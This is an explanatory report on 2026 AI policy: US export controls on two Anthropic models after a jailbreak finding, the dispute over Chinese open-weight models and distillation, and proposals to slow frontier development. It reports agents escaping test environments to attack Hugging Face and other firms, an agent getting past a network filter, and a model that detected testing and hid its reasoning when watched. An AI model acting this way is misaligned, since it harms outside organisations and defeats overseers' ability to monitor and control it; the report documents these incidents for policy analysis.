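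Most of the doubt is about whether access counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using Fable involves one. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release, because neither reveals the technology behind it. Fable users never see the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS's cloud-computing opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use as outside the regulations, were still on its website in June 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to close this gap, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control remote access.

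Commerce could plausibly reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a Chinese developer that collects enough of a model's answers can reproduce some of the model's abilities. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this argument because it has often warned that Chinese developers do this. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. The deemed-export rule excludes a program's machine-readable object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

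Commerce's other reply is that an individual answer could be controlled technology. If Fable explained how to build an attack tool that the regulations cover, the explanation might count as information necessary to develop the tool, and the user would certainly have received it. Rozenshtein thinks this is at least arguable. The argument has the advantage of matching what officials feared, and it resembles the 2014 opinion's reservation about technology that a server returns to a customer.

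It also supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. The accountant's questions about invoices would never produce a controlled answer. To stop her from using the model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep dangerous answers from people who wanted them. The legal argument would then depend on the same disputed facts about Amazon's finding.

BIS often uses is-informed letters for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually name particular buyers and often come before a public rule. The breadth of the Anthropic directive was new. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category for items without their own entry.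 Other developers could then tell whether their models were affected.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House raised some of the same questions in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process, what evidence it had of military-intelligence use, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They requested answers by 26 June.

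On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, so the court had little left to block, and the department could still try the same legal theory again.

### Security experts and rival developers

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities, that tools for testing code make everyone safer, and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The letter had over 100 signatories by the time Newstex published *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*.

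The first and third points are hard to reconcile, because if other models find flaws just as well, defenders lost little when these two went offline. The first point also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The signatories had a stronger case about the specific finding, because the work in Amazon's report was the sort that defenders do every day. Not all of them objected to regulation itself. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate companies and asks for a more transparent process.

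Anthropic also argued that if recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Every model on the market probably has such jailbreaks. But officials could apply a stricter standard only to models that would be exceptionally dangerous without their safeguards.

The precedent also threatened the products of Anthropic's rivals, though those companies might have picked up its customers while Fable was offline. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the letter, followed a government request, according to Wingrove and Metz and the company's announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, but Wingrove and Metz wrote that the government had approved them, which would have given officials a veto over OpenAI's first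 customers.

### Investors and foreign customers

Investors had a direct interest in the order. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company had since filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A valuation that high depends on companies all over the world paying for the best models. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. He thought the order would be bad for American technology companies if it was more than temporary.

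The immediate loss was smaller than feared, because Anthropic was subsidising Fable 5 at first by including it in paid subscriptions for two weeks before charging extra. Axios points out that the government had in effect cut short the period when the model cost most to offer. The greater risk was that customers would avoid long contracts with any American developer, or pay to keep a second supplier ready.

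*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages for which customers usually receive credits but shorter than those that let them cancel. It recommends contracts that explicitly cover government-ordered shutdowns and require suppliers to show that they can switch to another model.

The order applied to friendly and adversary countries alike, so an Indian bank needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence unit. Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos Preview with a handful of Indian organisations but had not yet shared the model with them, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Within five days of the order, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, published Hsiao (2026), *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for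 sovereign AI*. Sovereign AI means systems that a country controls for itself. Even before June, Europeans had worried that Washington would use access to AI for political leverage.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". The order also undercut the administration's programme to promote American AI exports. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the programme's strategy was evidently "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government".

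Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, compared the order with China's restrictions on rare earths, which led other countries to look for their own mines. He expected the order to help open models, which Washington cannot switch off. Customers may be able to react even faster than those countries did, because opening a mine takes years, while a company can often move its software to another model in days or weeks. However, customers that wanted the most capable model in June 2026 had few options outside the United States, so most would probably have added a supplier before leaving an American one.

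### Partial approval and withdrawal

On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. The terms, which Reddie quotes, also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Without this exemption, Anthropic had been unable to serve even a short list of known customers. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. About 200 firms had been in Project Glasswing earlier in the month, and its foreign members still had to wait.

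The letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic and the government could choose who used Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone who paid. Protection against misuse of Fable 5 therefore depended entirely on its safeguards, which were the subject of the dispute.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise what Amazon had found. It reported that this blocked the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If 1 per cent of attempts still succeeded, and if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

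1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Anthropic says that such attempts are rarely independent and that it would have many chances to notice the user and close the account. It also says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The repair made things worse for ordinary programmers, because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right about Amazon's report, the repair mainly reassured officials and removed little danger. It would have been more useful if the bypass could have done more than the report showed.

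Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on 30 June. He wrote on X that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter named three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane lists:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases;
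- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Its terms did not bind other developers.

Anthropic described broader promises in its own post. Before widely releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and staff to help them. It will report significant jailbreaks, share its research on attackers before publishing it, and set aside computing power for government tests. It also wants regulation to apply such rules to every frontier developer, in keeping with Amodei's call earlier that month for a power to block unsafe releases.

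Anthropic's promises go beyond the voluntary order of 2 June and leave it less free to decline a review. Declining one under the order breaks no agreement, but if Anthropic did so, Commerce could treat the refusal as a breach of the company's commitment on future releases and bring the controls back. The public wording is too general to show whether that would be a fair reading.

### How serious was the bypass?

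The trouble in June arose partly because officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Spencer Fane compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for software flaws. Two of the proposal's four criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The table applies them to the public facts about Amazon's finding.

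| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than existing tools allow | Low on Anthropic's tests, since eight other models produced the same exploit code |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, with several flaws found but only one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs little skill and few attempts | Unclear, since the bypass was simple but the flaws were minor |
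| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Fairly low at first, though Amazon reported it within two days of release |

On these facts the finding was minor, as Anthropic maintained. The third criterion is the most awkward for the company, which told officials in calls that the simplicity of the bypass was a reason not to worry. Under Anthropic's own proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it takes little effort to turn into an attack.

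The proposal would not have settled the argument on 12 June, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain and Anthropic was the one measuring it. The draft also gives no formula for combining the four scores and sets no level at which a government should step in. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

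Capability gain is also a standard that shifts over time, because it compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, including other AI models. The Commerce Department's 2024 study of open weights similarly compared them with closed models and search engines. This approach makes sense for a single decision, since blocking one source of an ability does little if people can get it from eight others. Over several years, however, developers could use it to justify steadily more dangerous models by pointing to what their competitors already sell. A fixed list of tasks that no public model should perform would avoid this, but companies and officials would have to agree on the list and withdraw any model already on sale that could perform a listed task.

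## Open-weight models and distillation, 2026

The Commerce Department could end access to Fable 5 in one evening because Anthropic controlled the service. About five weeks later, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that The Decoder describes as matching the top American models in several areas. American officials had no way to make Moonshot withdraw it, so they considered restricting the American companies that used it.

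### Why access controls fail on published weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer cut off their access, monitor what they do or keep the model's safeguards in place. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on China, estimated that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

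Running the largest models is harder than downloading them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. If each takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, the file comes to

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes,

which would fill the memory of ten H200 chips. That rules out a home computer, but a criminal group could rent the chips, and smaller open models need far less.

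American rules barely apply to such a model. The export regulations exclude published software, and Moonshot is not an American exporter. The review framework that the White House finished in August 2026 explicitly exempts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials could review an American open model before publication if its developer agreed, but a Chinese developer has little reason to submit one.

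A rule that restricts only closed models therefore keeps an ability scarce for about as long as open models take to catch up. Holding a closed model back for five months while defenders repair their software can be very useful, but a two-year delay would mostly send its customers to an open model with the same ability and no monitoring.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks.

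The timeline since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April fits those estimates. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start of about five months.

The committee cites Zhipu's model as a sign that Chinese developers are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But five months is within the British range, so this case suggests that the lag was about as short as researchers had measured and had not suddenly closed. The committee also does not name the American developer in its foreword, and most American developers would gain from alarm about Chinese competitors.

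Estimates of how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend heavily on the tests used. A developer can train a model on problems like those in a popular benchmark, which makes the model look closer to the frontier than it is on unfamiliar work. Release dates can also mislead, because a company may use a closed model internally for months before anyone outside can test it.

CNAS (2026) argues that officials should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. Capability is the better measure for misuse, because an open model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if a closed model could do it better. The lag is more useful to officials whose main worry is that China will overtake the United States.

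### Kimi K3 and the proposed restrictions

Kimi K3's release in mid-July set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. It also revived plans that the Trump administration had dropped a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List and issuing a security advisory to discourage American customers. They had also considered an executive order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches, and rules under Commerce's powers over technology supply chains. Opponents of regulation inside the administration had blocked all four measures, but some of those opponents had left by July.

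An Entity List designation would do less than its supporters might expect, because the list mainly restricts what people send to a company, not what they download from it. Axios' source had said a designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Zhipu was already on the list. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, still used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems during a test in July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). A designation would probably work by making American cloud companies and investors nervous.

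Supporters of restrictions feared that American businesses would come to depend on Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes its main figures from the House investigation. In August, 60 per cent of American token requests (a token is a word or part of one) on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

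OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they are probably more willing than most to use a cheap foreign model. The count also measures tokens, not spending. If every open-weight token cost a thirtieth as much as a closed one, 60 per cent of the tokens would account for only about 5 per cent of the spending. But the count excludes open models that companies run on their own machines, so nobody knows the true share.

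The House committees compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer stops cooperating, and a company can test it in isolation. But a company that has built its products around one family of models may find it expensive to switch if the next version is restricted or costs more.

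Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models are less secure for the companies that use them. CNAS reports that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, a serious fault in software that reads strangers' emails or websites. The committees also warned of dangers that ordinary evaluations might miss. Uren calls that argument "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have hidden faults. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the investigators that it treats everything the models produce as untrusted.

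The committees also cited break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are a reason to worry about powerful open-weight models, but keeping Airbnb or DoorDash from using them would not have stopped the attacker.

### What the companies wanted

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in late July asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Amodei said in a 27 July statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban.

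His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the models are open, and the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army. He also worries about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Open weights may increase this risk, but American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, so he thinks banning them from using Chinese models would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

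Amodei wants three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology, an attacker might make a virus quickly from common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

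The testing proposal could still keep some open models off the market. Users can remove most of an open model's safeguards, so a strict pass mark could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable weights. Amodei says testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and he points to research on training methods that might make them safer. He also accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective. Until it included China, the burden would fall on American open-weight developers, while Moonshot could publish as before.

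David Sacks, still an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies had been warning officials about powerful open weights. Two days later, Sacks' side gained OpenAI's signature on the industry letter. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei's denial is narrower, covering only a ban on open weights. All three of his measures would also help Anthropic commercially, but a ban would have helped it more directly, and he argued against one.

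Meta signed the letter too. When it released its open-weight Muse Glimmer in August, Mark Zuckerberg urged the government to lower the barriers to American open models, which is a different argument from defending Chinese ones. If American companies choose Kimi because no domestic model is as cheap and capable, the government can reduce their dependence on it by making American competitors easier to publish. The House committees likewise recommended building an American alternative. Fewer barriers would help Meta but would not reduce misuse, because an attacker can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

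Restrictions would affect smaller companies more immediately. A coalition of 200 of them told officials that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the spread of Chinese models, according to The Week's *AI*. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company like that could not simply switch to Claude, because Anthropic does not release weights for others to retrain. It would need another open model of similar quality and probably months of work.

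Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, as TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reported. Business Standard points out that Nvidia could profit from Chinese models in the United States even after losing the Chinese chip market, because businesses that run them need computing power. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, so it stands to gain whichever country's open models succeed.

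Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that a source at a leading Chinese laboratory said Chinese developers feared Washington would make it illegal to download or deploy their models. Experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said that American companies chose the models freely and that a ban would be hard to enforce. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) explains that openness benefits Chinese developers because wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Publishing weights also suits a company short of chips, because its foreign users supply their own.

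### Where the restrictions stand

After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times report. By mid-November it had neither restricted Chinese AI companies over their models nor punished them for distillation. A Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, says officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb replied that it runs overwhelmingly on American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States.

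| Proposal | What it would do | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General ban | Stop American companies using Chinese models | Not adopted |
| Public disclosure | Make companies say that they use them | Under discussion |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies, and models derived from them | Not yet law |
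| China FIREWALL Act | Bar all federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
| Sanctions or Entity List | Punish companies that distil American models | Threatened, not used |

In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) expects even the procurement bills to discourage private use. A software company that sells to both hospitals and the Pentagon would have to maintain two versions of its product or drop the Chinese model. The House committees would go further and remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

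The government itself has been inconsistent. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### What distillation can copy

In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Answers that include written reasoning are especially valuable for this because they show the steps as well as the result. Amodei says distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly evade the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

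OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Because each account may look ordinary, a developer has to look for accounts that act together.

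The government then made the same accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo, and on 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory. It named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), MeriTalk reported. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

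If the companies and agencies identified the accounts correctly, distillation happened on a large scale. It is much less clear how far the Chinese models depended on it. At 1,000 tokens each, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reported using to train V3. However, a small set of excellent answers can greatly improve a model late in training, when developers teach it to reason and write code.

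Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, but Fable was on public sale for only a few days in June and again from 1 July. Moonshot had at most about three weeks of access before it launched K3. That is enough time to refine a nearly finished model but not to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, possibly including earlier Claude models. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and that Huang disagreed.

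### Stopping it, and the case for leaving it alone

Developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive. These terms are difficult to enforce against a company in Beijing that opened accounts under false names. Blocking the accounts is quicker, but when Anthropic did so, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", as PBS reported. He thought it would help if American developers shared what they knew.

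Zhou describes stronger defences that Anthropic introduced in October. Customers can no longer edit the history of a conversation, which had been a way to draw out the model's reasoning. A two-stage detector looks for bulk extraction, and suspected distillers have lower usage limits and are charged for requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic said that with these measures, outsiders could extract 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning.

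It also put the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent. If that is a rate per customer, up to 1,000 of every million honest customers could still be wrongly flagged. The defences do less to protect the final answers, which paying customers must be able to see. Anthropic acknowledged that a distiller it blocks can move to another American company with weaker protection.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. Sanctions could hurt a company like Moonshot, which was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, by deterring banks and foreign investors, but they would not remove models it had already published. To use sanctions fairly, officials would need to show that a company had deceived an American developer, not just that the two companies' models gave similar answers.

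In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the industry letter defended distillation as a widely used technique in a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic and the three agencies also call the technique legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Fortune (2026) asked how to distinguish misuse from standard practice.

Whether distillation is wrong depends partly on how the distiller got the model's answers. Opening thousands of accounts under false names, in a country where the seller does not offer its service, is deception however the answers are used. A customer who pays openly and then trains a rival model has broken a contract that the seller wrote for its own protection. Anthropic's moral case against that customer is weaker, because American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without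 asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Kratsios drew a similar distinction when he condemned "large-scale, covert" distillation and defended legitimate uses, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported.

Just Security notes that a distilled model may gain much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and that anyone can use it if its developer publishes the weights. Amodei's proposals on chips, distillation and testing are therefore closely connected. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the combination of the new anti-distillation measures and November's chip rules as a short-term "total lockdown", according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

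### China's own limits

Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, mainly to control what the chatbots tell Chinese users. It has not stopped developers from publishing weights for foreigners, and the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

Access to Chinese models may become more restricted. In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described the US and Chinese governments as tightening their control over frontier models. In November, the House committees wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Some Chinese developers have also begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

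Beijing would have much the same reasons as Washington to limit open-weight releases. China's most capable open models help foreign armies and criminals as well as foreign customers, and a developer that publishes its weights lets American competitors study its work for free. With limits, China would lose some of the influence it has gained by giving models away. Kimi K3 and earlier models would remain available because their weights are already public, but American companies that had counted on free upgrades would have to pay for the next generation or find another supplier.

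## Proposals to slow or license frontier development, 2026

While officials argued over Chinese models in the summer of 2026, several American developers began to say that they were developing AI too fast. Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous, but by 2026 both had made those promises depend on what their rivals did.

### Promises that depended on rivals

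In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test its models for certain dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, it would need matching safeguards, including better protection of its weights, and Anthropic would stop training until they were ready.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, because they might carry on without it. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives another reason to revise such policies. He writes that requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of compliance work, while some of the biggest dangers are not covered. That is a good reason to change the thresholds but does not justify dropping the pledge.

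OpenAI had a similar exception. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points to a 2025 change in its safety framework that lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Each clause is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that neither company is bound to pause in a close race, when a pause might be most useful.

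### The July break-in and the pauses that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the break-ins on 21 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

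On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. It reported a fourth case in September. The incidents show that two leading developers could not reliably keep their models inside a test. They provide little evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, because all these models were in exercises that told them to hack something.

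Sam Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. More pauses followed. In the table, "pretraining" is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. "Reinforcement learning" is a later stage, in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

| When | Company | What it paused | For how long |
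|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier reinforcement learning exercises | Several weeks for the exercises |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Until it had more safeguards |
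| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI announced the September pause after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

These measures did not take any products away from customers. Both companies kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to slow the work, not stop it, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed pretraining their successor.

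A pause also doesn't commit a company to act on what it learns. OpenAI used its August pause to tighten security and run more tests on Astra, the model it released in September. Rodriguez says that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, but OpenAI alone decided how much assurance was enough, and it released the model anyway.

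### From blocking releases to slowing development

Amodei's June essay dealt with the release of frontier models, which he compared to aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would be tested for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency or government-licensed private bodies could run the tests. Officials could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, and there would be protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Commerce had shut down Anthropic's own models that month without such protection.

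The July incidents happened while developers were still training models or using them only in-house, which a release rule does not cover. On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories wanted Washington to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

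The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. That made the letter easy to sign. According to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI backed it as a company, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

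OpenAI went further on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national safety rules. It had already asked for compulsory CAISI tests in June.

Three days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come to slow down, and gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not explain in the essay how he arrived at that forecast.

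He also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study with the extra time. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
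- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wanted a waiver. It also describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

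Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk's support was more limited. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a finished model would protect the public from its misuse, but the developer could still use it to build the next one, which was what worried Amodei most.

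### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a law. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but doesn't say what would persuade it.

The new outline gives officials much more power than the June one did, letting them block training and internal use as well as releases. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two further limits. First, a qualified agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds, and could stop the training or use of a model that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Second, after training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models.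 The agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

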